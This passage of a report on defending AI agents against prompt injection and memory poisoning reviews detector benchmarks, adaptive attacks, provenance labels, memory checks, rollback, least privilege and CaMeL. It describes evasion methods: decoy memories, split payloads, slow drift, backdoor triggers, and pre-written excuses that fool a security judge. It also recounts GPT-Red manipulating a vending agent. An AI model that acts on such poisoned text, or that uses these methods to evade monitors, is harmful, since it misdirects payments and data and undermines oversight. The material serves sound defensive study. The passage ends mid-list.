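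Training changes the main model so that it keeps to its user's task even when an injected command reaches it. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model built to attack its other models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-Red and a group of defender models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, for instance by getting it to follow an injected command. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. If they were rewarded only for resisting, a defender could do well by ignoring everything it read. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, and the defenders learn from those too.

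OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. In its tests, OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

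### What four detectors caught

Dash and colleagues tested four of these defences on payloads from MPBench and on harmless text. They also retrained or adapted three of the defences using examples of memory poisoning. The last two columns separate payloads that contain a recognisable pattern (strong-signal) from those that don't (weak-signal).

| Detector | Poisoned items caught | False alarms on harmless items | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught |
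|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

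PromptArmor did best overall but missed more than half of the weak-signal payloads. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as poisoned text, so a flag made it more likely that the text was harmless.

Retraining had mixed effects. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal payloads but slightly fewer strong-signal ones, and it raised 16 times as many false alarms. CommandSans improved on every measure, mostly by raising fewer false alarms, though it still flagged about one harmless item in 12. PromptArmor got worse. No version caught even half of the weak-signal payloads, and Dash and colleagues attribute the weakness to the approach, not to the choice of model or training data.

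Their false password procedure, for instance, would be good advice if it gave the company's real web address. A detector that sees only the text cannot tell which address is real, however many poisoned examples it has been given. Fei and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any program that judges by text alone. A comment saying that a supplier's deliveries have become faster is even harder to judge, because the shop may not know whether it is true.

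Gao and colleagues found that checks made when an agent saves a memory also miss records that do damage only in combination or after a trigger. An attacker can also plant a decoy for the detector to find. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves several memories, including a suspicious-looking decoy and an ordinary-looking memory that makes the agent send the payment to the attacker. A content check flags the decoy, but removing it doesn't stop the theft.

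### One poisoned comment in 10,000

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% causes trouble when poisoned text is rare. Suppose the shop sells through a large marketplace that receives a million comments, and assume that one in 10,000 is poisoned. With PromptArmor's rates, the results would be:

Poisoned comments: 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100

Caught: 100 × 0.6767 ≈ 68

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real: 68 / (68 + 10,000) ≈ 0.7%

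About one alarm in 150 would be real, and 32 of the 100 poisoned comments would still reach the agent. PIGuard would raise only about 3,300 false alarms, but it would miss 62 of the poisoned comments.

The marketplace could block everything that PromptArmor flags. Its agent would lose 1% of the honest comments, which hardly matters if it only needs a general idea of what customers think. People could still read the blocked comments on the website. Blocking is much harder to justify for a personal agent that handles email, because the 1% of honest messages it lost might include an invoice or a hospital appointment. PromptArmor would probably also flag some kinds of honest comments more often than others. Comments that give instructions, such as advice to always order a size up, look more like payloads than simple praise does.

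At a minute per alarm, a human reviewer would need about 168 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, to find 68 poisoned comments. The reviewer would see about 150 harmless comments for every poisoned one and might soon start approving them without much thought. Even a careful reviewer might pass a false claim about a supplier's deliveries, since it looks no more suspicious to a person than to a detector. Review makes more sense where there is less text, such as when someone checks only the comments that the agent is about to save as lasting notes.

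The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it probably comes from only about 300 harmless items, of which PromptArmor flagged three. MPBench contains 2,997 harmless examples, but all seven false-alarm rates in the detector test are multiples of one in 300. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, which would mean between 2,000 and 30,000 false alarms in the example.

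An attacker can also post more than once. If PromptArmor judged each comment independently, an attacker who posted five differently worded payloads would get at least one past it 86% of the time:

1 − 0.6767⁵ ≈ 0.86

### How well current models resist

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests use GPT-Red, and OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks of that kind. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

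The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when one program scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. The two companies' Gray Swan figures may come from different sets of attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

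A Gray Swan comparison from November 2025 found attack success rates as high as 92% for a group of models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The comparison is too old to describe Google's current models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since September, and resistance to attack doesn't always improve from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had to adjust both models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its safety rules, so this doesn't show that the models also got worse at resisting injections.

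#### Attempts and settings

Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. In the November 2025 test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate for 100 attempts would have been about 99%. So some attacks probably almost never worked, while others worked after repeated attempts. The rate for many attempts matters more to the shop, because an attacker can keep posting comments under new names.

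A result from one setting may also not hold in another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

#### No figure for memory

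None of these figures measures what an agent saves to memory or does in a later session. OpenAI's section on prompt injection describes attacks that redirect an agent towards harmful actions, such as stealing data or making payments, but mentions no test in which a later session reads the planted text.

In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks on the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. That rate comes from OpenAI's test environments, so a company can't treat it as an estimate of how often a poisoned memory would influence its own agent. Some public benchmarks don't measure that either. AgentDojo, for example, measures an attack's effect only in the session where the agent reads the payload, as Dash and colleagues point out.

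### Attacks tuned against a defence

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, which shows how a defence handles attackers who know nothing about it. An adaptive attacker tries a payload, sees what happens and revises it. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. After each attempt, a program labels the result as successful, partially successful, detected or ignored, and adds a short explanation. A language model then rewrites the payload using the results of all earlier attempts. If the agent keeps detecting the payloads, the program tries a different kind of disguise.

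The defender may never see an attacker's failed attempts, because the attacker can practise in a simulation first. GPT-Red did this before it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, offer a new $100 item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how much adaptation helps attackers. The researchers tried fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences and kept the most successful attack of each type for each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best against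 fixed attacks, a group that included PIGuard.

One reason the paper gives is that many defences evaluate each piece of text separately, without checking whether acting on it would serve the user's task. The other is that training against attacks works poorly when the examples leave out a strategy that an attacker later uses. GPT-Red is meant to solve the second problem by generating a wide variety of attacks, but a model trained on them may still be weak against strategies that GPT-Red never finds.

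Results from 2025 were worse for defenders. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a study of eight published defences against indirect injection, in which adaptive attacks got past each one more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks. One payload that got past a commercial detector presented deleting a file as part of a company's record-keeping policy, much like Dash and colleagues' false facts. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking simple attacks.

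*PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its detector has low error rates even against AgentVigil, a program that generates new attacks and keeps the most successful ones. But those attacks came from AgentDojo, where the payload tells the agent to do something, and Dash and colleagues found that PromptArmor handles such payloads much better than payloads that state plausible facts. A different adaptive attack might also have been more successful than AgentVigil.

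Chen and colleagues found that tuning the payloads against DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the attack success rate from 32.9% to 47.8% when the agent had no defence, but only from 3.3% to 4.1% when it had an injection detector. They seem to have tuned the payloads before switching the detector on. If so, the test shows that the detector stops most attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but not how well it would work against attacks that were.

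*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave its attacker hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This presumably works because the program can search for specific secrets. The shop could search its agent's emails for passwords in the same way, but it has no list of bad supplier recommendations to compare with the agent's advice.

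### Checks across several steps

Rewording a payload can deceive a detector that reads one text at a time, but the attacker still needs the agent to act eventually. A 2026 study in the journal *IEEE Access* therefore followed agents with memory through 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. One of the study's two researchers describes it in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*.

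Checks on single steps could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until the effects appeared in later interactions. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger arrives, so its earlier actions contain no mistake to find. With slow drift, each step changes the agent's behaviour only a little. The shop's agent might give a favoured supplier 30% of its orders one week and 33% the next. Each order could look reasonable on its own, but after ten weeks at that pace the supplier would have 60%. Comparing this week's orders with those from ten weeks ago would reveal the change.

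In a longer account in Stuff, the researcher adds that an agent could look worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack fully developed, so a company shouldn't assume that an agent is safe because a worrying pattern has faded. The researchers recommend testing agents over whole sequences of interactions. Neither article gives detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how much this would improve detection. Orders may also shift because a supplier has really improved, which could look like drift, so someone would have to find out why they had shifted.

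Poisoned text is easier to detect in a test over several sessions than in a real attack, because the tester knows the payload. *MemoryDojo* compares the memory before and after the session that receives the payload, and uses a language model to check for exact, reworded or partial copies of it. A company monitoring its own agent doesn't have the payload to compare with. It may not know a backdoor's trigger either, so even a long test could finish without activating the backdoor.

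Some attacks produce a recognisable sequence of actions even when their wording is unknown. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up memories with a tool and can send email. If the attacker's address is in memory, the agent has to look it up before it can send stolen data there. Sessions without data theft rarely contained a memory lookup followed by an email. A program can search the agent's log for this pattern without judging any text, so a more convincing payload doesn't help the attacker avoid this check.

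The method works only if the lookup appears in the log. An agent such as HERMES, which loads its memory automatically, can use a poisoned address without making a separate call. The method might also raise many more false alarms with an ordinary office assistant than with the agents in Leong's tests, because an office assistant routinely looks up a colleague's address and then writes to them.

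## Checking, tracing and removing stored memories

In this example, the planted comment praises some glasses and falsely claims that their supplier's deliveries have become much faster. A detector on incoming text checks the comment only once. If the comment passes, the shop can still control what the agent saves from it, record where each note came from, check notes again when they are retrieved, and delete them later. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups such defences by whether they act when the agent writes a memory, when it reads one, or just before it uses one.

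### A narrow rule on what to save

The easiest protection is not to save the claim. The shop could tell its agent to keep only product faults from customer comments and to take facts about suppliers only from staff. The comment could then mislead the agent for one morning at most. Dash and colleagues found that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to exploit. However, the agent would also fail to save honest remarks, such as a customer's warning that a supplier is about to close.

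A rule to save whatever seems useful protects much less, because a claim about faster deliveries would be useful if it were true. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested this on office assistants with poisoned emails and calendar invitations. A-MAC, an existing filter that scores memories for usefulness, let in 84% of the poisoned memories on average. When models were just asked whether each memory would be useful, GPT-5.4-mini let in about 97% of the poisoned ones and DeepSeek V4 Flash let in about 80%. The small Llama 3.1 8B blocked more, but it also blocked honest memories.

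### A check before saving

The same paper proposes a defence called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model rates each candidate memory from 0 to 1 for its origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and usefulness (u). A program then calculates a usefulness score U and a risk score V:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The program saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted sender.

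If a stranger's comment told the agent always to use one supplier, V would be 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the program would reject it. The planted comment states a fact, so its V is 0 whoever wrote it. If the model rates it moderately useful and moderately reliable, U is 0.5 and the program saves it. A false email address would have a V of only 0.08, and even a stranger's workflow would have a V of 0.56, just under the limit. This may partly explain why the middle level still let in 70 to 84% of the poisoned memories with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

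The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects any memory that a model classifies as likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully, and a second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. On average, it admitted 15% of poisoned memories with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. With a further check at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour, except with Llama, where 20% did. Without a defence, poisoned memories took effect about 60% of the time.

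These results are for politely worded payloads, of which PromptArmor caught only 6%. The loss of usefulness was small. For one memory system, the score for how closely answers matched a reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. But the attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They also tested an office assistant over a simulated working week, while the shop's agent reads strangers' text all day.

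#### Trust scores

Sunil and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack with genuine records in memory and also tested a defence based on trust scores. A first filter looks for suspicious phrases and can use a model as a second check. After the agent answers, the defence scores the resulting record from 0 to 1, based on whether its code is safe, relevant and correct. Only records with high scores enter memory. Scores fall as records age, and the agent ignores records whose scores drop too low.

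The test used 101 poisoned queries and two models, each of which served as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 records that reached it, which kept out poisoned records but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of them were poisoned. All 54 contained "Knowledge:", one of the phrases the first filter was meant to look for. Filtering at retrieval would not have helped, because the poisoned records had the same score as the clean ones.

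The score mostly measured how confident the model was in its own work, so a payload that the agent accepted also passed the guard. In testing, the defence could also compare answers with the correct ones, which a working hospital or shop wouldn't have.

#### Forcepoint's risk points

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an August 2026 post for the security company Forcepoint, proposes giving each memory a risk score. A phrase such as "from now on" adds 30 points, as does an unfamiliar contact or company. A contradiction with an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as payments or suppliers adds 20. The system also rates the source, treating an unknown web page as riskier than a company wiki. It can reject a risky memory, quarantine it or ask the user to confirm it.

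The planted comment would score only 20 points, not counting its source, for which the post gives no number. It concerns a supplier the shop already knows, gives no instruction and contradicts nothing in the notes. A genuine supplier's email saying "from now on, send orders to our new address" could score 120. Holding that email for confirmation makes sense because fraudsters send similar ones, but the planted comment's false claim about deliveries would probably get through. Asking staff about every comment would take up their time, and they may not know whether a comment is true.

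Forcepoint, the vendor that proposed this, has not measured how well it works. The company published a short demonstration program with one invented web page, but no figures for how many attacks the method stops or how many legitimate memories it blocks.

### Labels for where a memory came from

A claim about deliveries reads the same whether it comes from the stockroom or a stranger, so checking its wording doesn't reveal the source. The program around the agent can often identify the source and save it with the note as provenance. Wording checks can also raise many false alarms. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), they flagged 35 to 50% of harmless sessions, while checks on how each message arrived avoided this problem. The test used only 20 harmless sessions per check, so the exact rates are uncertain.

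The program should set the label, not the model, because the model could follow an instruction in the comment to write "confirmed by staff". *Membrane* (2026), a system that stores lessons from past attacks, likewise lets a model write the content of each entry but not the fields that determine how much authority the entry has.

A label in the context helps only if it changes the model's behavior. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested this with malicious messages sent from one agent to another. A strongly worded warning that the source was untrusted cut the share of attacks the model failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. A milder warning had about a quarter to a half of that effect. The strong warning helped less when the attacker added a line that made the message appear to come from the user. Records in memory of earlier successes or failures had a larger effect than any label,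 so a false record of success might outweigh a warning.

Some systems sign each entry with a secret key to detect entries inserted directly into the store. This doesn't catch the note that results from the planted comment, because the shop's agent writes that note itself and it gets a valid signature. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes such signatures, also tests this case and adds a majority vote over random subsets of the memories. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves which component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true.

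#### How a summary loses its sources

Suppose the agent summarizes forty comments as "Customers find the supplier quick." The program can record that the agent wrote this sentence with all forty comments in its context, but it can't determine which comments led to the claim. If it labels the sentence only with its immediate author, the agent, a stranger's claim looks like the shop's own observation.

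A more cautious program would give the summary the lowest trust rating of anything that went into it:

trust(summary) = min(trust(c₁), …, trust(cₙ))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the texts that the agent summarised. This rule follows taint tracking, an established security technique that marks whatever comes from untrusted input as untrusted. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) adapts the technique to agent memory. The drawback is that a summary of thirty staff notes and one customer comment gets the comment's low rating. After a few rounds of summarising, most of the shop's notes could have the lowest rating, and the labels would no longer help the agent choose between them.

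The shop can reduce this problem by summarising staff notes and customer comments separately. It could also have the model cite the comment behind each statement, which would make the notes easier to check. But the model might cite the wrong comment, or an attacker's text might influence which one it cites.

### Checks when a memory returns

With labels in place, a search can take trust into account as well as similarity. In the earlier example, the planted note scored 0.93 for similarity to the staff member's question and the honest note about broken crates scored 0.73. If customer comments have a trust rating of 0.5 and staff notes 1, multiplying the two gives:

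Planted note: 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47

Honest note: 0.73 × 1 = 0.73

The honest note now ranks first. But if no staff member had written about the supplier, the planted note would still be at the top. Honest customer comments would also drop below less relevant staff notes.

AM-Sentry's retrieval check is stricter and drops memories that are irrelevant, contain commands, contradict trusted information or include unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. The last rule would stop the planted note, but if applied strictly, it would also remove most honest reviews, since the shop can rarely verify what a customer writes. Filtering this strictly may be acceptable for an office assistant, but not for an agent whose job is to learn what customers think.

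#### Comparing related memories

*A-MemGuard* compares the retrieved memories with each other. A model writes out the reasoning that each memory would lead to for the current request, then reduces it to a chain of steps, ρ. The agent keeps memory i only if

S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}) ≤ τ

S measures how much that chain differs from the others, K is the number of retrieved memories and τ is a threshold. If four notes suggest comparing breakages and prices, and the planted one suggests ordering at once because the supplier is fast, the planted note stands out. The system saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a match.

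The researchers report that the defence cut attack success by more than 95%, and by more than 60% for attacks in which the agent's own errors reinforce each other. On harmless tasks, it was more accurate than every other defence they compared it with.

An outside test found many more false alarms than that suggests. *MAFIA* (2026) ran the published code with GPT-5.4-mini on medical records poisoned by MINJA. In six of the patient pairs tested, the check flagged 59 to 78% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, but also 40 to 45% of the honest ones. A false alarm may do more harm than losing one memory, because the system also saves the honest record's reasoning as a mistake to avoid. However, the test used 90 poisoned records per pair, and A-MemGuard's design assumes only a small fraction of the memory is malicious.

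According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records but fails when the attacker floods the memory with forgeries that agree with each other. If the agent retrieves three planted notes and two honest ones, the honest notes look anomalous. A-MemGuard also has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves a single record, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case.

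In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for coordinated attacks by checking the entries' metadata, such as who wrote them and when. Three comments from new accounts within a few minutes would be suspicious even if each sounded ordinary. An attacker who posted from older accounts over several weeks would be harder to detect.

### Entries that do harm together

The main objection to checking each memory before saving it is that a payload can be split across several entries, as some are in Gao and colleagues' *MemPoison* benchmark. At the shop, one comment might mention that the glassware supplier has opened a second order desk, another that the new desk ships faster, and a third its email address, which belongs to the attacker. Each comment could pass a check on its own, but if the agent later retrieves all three, it may send the shop's order to the attacker.

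The researchers measure this by removing entries from the retrieved set and seeing how the answer changes:

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Δᵢ is the change in the answer after removing entry i, Δⱼ the change after removing entry j, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing both. Suppose a change from a harmful answer to a correct one counts as 1. If the harm needs both entries, removing either one stops it, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only the first entry is harmful, Ω is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

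The table shows how often poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended result, averaged over ten models. A triggered entry takes effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. The last column gives accuracy with unpoisoned memory.

| Defence | Single entry | Split payload | Triggered entry | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
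| Ranking by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Sunil and colleagues' input moderation | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% | 93.6% |
| Sunil and colleagues' memory sanitisation | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

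The consistency check reduced single-entry attacks by 89%, split payloads by 56% and triggered entries by 64%. Gao and colleagues are therefore right that such checks leave a gap, but this one still stopped more than half of the attacks designed to exploit it. Some of the triggered entries also looked less harmless than Gao and colleagues suggest. One told the agent to blind-copy every month-end report to an outside address, which a careful judge could recognise as suspicious when the agent saved it.

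Ranking by source did little against single entries but worked well against split payloads, probably because the attack can fail if any part drops out of the results. The two methods from Sunil and colleagues also did better here than in the tests Sunil's group ran, so the methods' earlier failures may have come more from the models and thresholds than from the basic idea.

Checking every combination of notes before saving would be impractical, because a store of 1,000 notes contains about 166 million possible groups of three. Checking only the few notes that the agent retrieves for a request, as a group, takes much less computation. The checker would still need another source to confirm that the new order desk exists.

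### A separate memory for security

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, give the agent's supervisor a memory of its own. Their system, ShadowMem, keeps short notes on security during a session, such as what the user asked for and whether a file was confidential. In slightly simplified notation, it works as follows:

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

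dₜ = J(aₜ, mₜ)

At each step, the memory manager updates the notes with what happened in the previous step. A judge then reads the notes and decides whether to allow the agent's next action. One small model with 4 billion parameters does both jobs. Its training used labelled sessions and rewarded correct decisions and notes that led to correct decisions later.

In one test, malicious users gave the agent a series of harmless-looking requests that added up to an attack. ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. In another test, attackers placed new injections in tool results as the session went on. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 62.2% to 59.5%. ShadowMem used roughly 3,000 to 7,000 extra tokens per task.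 Training was essential, because the untrained version blocked every harmless task as well as every attack in the first test.

However, Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the threats they consider, so these results don't show that ShadowMem would protect the shop's notes. One of their tests suggests why it might not. An attacker who could read the security notes succeeded 25% of the time by writing innocent explanations in advance for everything suspicious. Those explanations worked because nothing in the session contradicted them. Similarly, if a saved note praises the supplier's speed, an order from that supplier fits the staff member's request and gives the judge no obvious reason to flag it.

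### Quarantine and later review

A company that is unsure about a memory can quarantine it, storing it where the agent can't retrieve it until somebody decides whether to keep it. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* lists quarantine as an option in Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the security organisation OWASP that checks both reads and writes. Vectorize's own product, Hindsight, checks only writes and has dropped quarantine. Quarantine avoids losing useful notes permanently, but the agent can't use them in the meantime.

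Later events can provide evidence about a stored memory that checking its text could not. For example, if a shop has stored a note saying that a supplier now delivers faster, and the supplier's next three crates arrive late, the shop has a reason to doubt the note. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a memory system that supports this kind of review. With each record of past work, it stores a verifier's judgement, how often the agent has used the record, and which other records conflict with it. The system uses this information to give risky records less weight and retire outdated ones.

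MemGuard outperformed ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. These gains were in completing tasks, not stopping attacks, but they suggest that reviewing memories needn't make an agent less useful. However, the shop may have to place several bad orders before the evidence appears. A false claim that is never tested could remain indefinitely.

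### Finding and removing what the comment left behind

Deleting the false comment from the website doesn't remove the agent's notes. The shop has to find every entry that came from the comment, including reworded ones. Searching for the supplier's name would find some of them, along with many legitimate notes, but could miss a general rule to prefer fast suppliers.

Records of when each entry was written make the search more systematic. *MemoryDojo* links each stored entry to the session in which it was written. In one run, its records linked a block of text that Letta supplied before session 20 to the poisoned first session. A company could start with the session in which the agent read the comment and list everything the agent saved then. It could then find later sessions in which the agent retrieved those entries, and add what the agent saved in them. The list would also include accurate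 notes written while the false one was in the context. If the agent loads all its memory every time, the list would include everything it has saved since the comment arrived.

If two notes make the same false claim, removing only one may change nothing. Payloads in *MemoryDojo* often spread to later entries, and missing one copy can undo the repair. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as a failure if the malicious meaning survives or if honest information disappears with it.

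Removing poisoned entries usually corrects the answers they corrupted. When Gao and colleagues took them out of the retrieved set, 89 to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. But they had planted the entries themselves, so they knew which ones to remove.

Consumer assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT let users delete saved memories. This works well for an obvious error, like a wrong age, but less well for a plausible claim about a supplier, because the user has to notice that it is false first.

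#### Restoring an earlier copy

If the shop can't find every entry, it can restore a copy of the memory made before the attack. Vectorize lists snapshots and rollback among Agent Memory Guard's features, and reports that Hindsight has neither. Suppose the comment arrived on 1 March and the shop discovers it on 22 March. Restoring the copy from 28 February removes every note derived from the comment, but also three weeks of legitimate notes.

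The shop could recover some of these by having the agent reread the emails and comments without the planted one. That would mean repeating three weeks' worth of processing, and the agent may not save the same things the second time. It also requires the original texts, some of which may be gone, as Claude Code's old session transcripts would be.

The shop also has to know when the false note entered the memory. If it keeps copies for 30 days and discovers the comment after 60, every copy contains the note. Restoring a clean copy fixes only the memory. If the agent has used the note to write a skill or prompt stored elsewhere, the shop has to repair that separately. It also has to deal with the glassware it has already ordered.

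## Limiting what poisoned text can make an agent do

Some poisoned comments and notes will get past every check, and the shop may never find them. It can still limit what an agent can do after reading one, as David C recommends for prompt injection in general.

### Fewer tools and fewer destinations

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. The shop's comment reader only needs to read comments and save notes, so the shop can leave out tools for sending email, making payments or running code. No payload can then get the reader to use those tools, and a command like the one in agentjacking would do nothing. But the reader can still save a false note, and the agent that later orders glassware needs permission to place orders.

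The shop could also set permissions separately for each request. Progent, a defence from 2025, has a model write a list of allowed tools and arguments based on the user's request, and ordinary code blocks every call that the list doesn't allow. The list for a request to summarise comments would not allow payments. The agent needs a new list for each request, though. Fei and colleagues found that an agent limited to the list from its first request completed the next task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when it got a new list each time.

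If an agent handles private data, the shop can limit where the agent sends it, for example by allowing email only to staff and known suppliers. The list of allowed destinations must be kept up to date. The ForcedLeak attack, for example, relied on a trusted domain that had expired. The limits must also cover read-only tools, because an agent can leak data by including it in a web address it opens. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested an attack that told agents to open the attacker's address with a read-only tool. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts on undefended agents, and in none when a program refused every address that wasn't in the user's request.

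### Asking a person first

An agent can ask a person for approval before it does anything risky. If the shop requires approval for every payment, a poisoned note alone can't cause a payment. But this works only if the person thinks about each request.

People often don't check an agent's actions before it takes them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, since approving each action could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails overall. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) looked at how software practitioners make these decisions and suggests that repeated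 approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Even a careful person may lack the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain them. For example, a prompt to approve a £500 payment to a known supplier looks normal, but it doesn't show that the agent chose this supplier because of a stranger's comment.

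According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative commercial agents offer is often an automatic reviewer, another language model that may give users little control. Poisoned text could mislead that model too. Another option is to interrupt the user only for actions that seem especially risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that this was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few prompts, and that no product had adopted it.

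### Separate models for reading and planning

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a design Willison proposed in 2023 that uses two models, a planner and a reader. The planner handles the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. The reader processes the outside text but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's results by name, so it can tell the program to show "summary 1" to the user without receiving the summary's text.

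An attacker can still influence the planner's actions through those results. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the reader to return the attacker's address instead. The planner then follows the user's request but sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL uses labels

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from, a technique called information-flow control. It works in three steps:

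1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything from outside.
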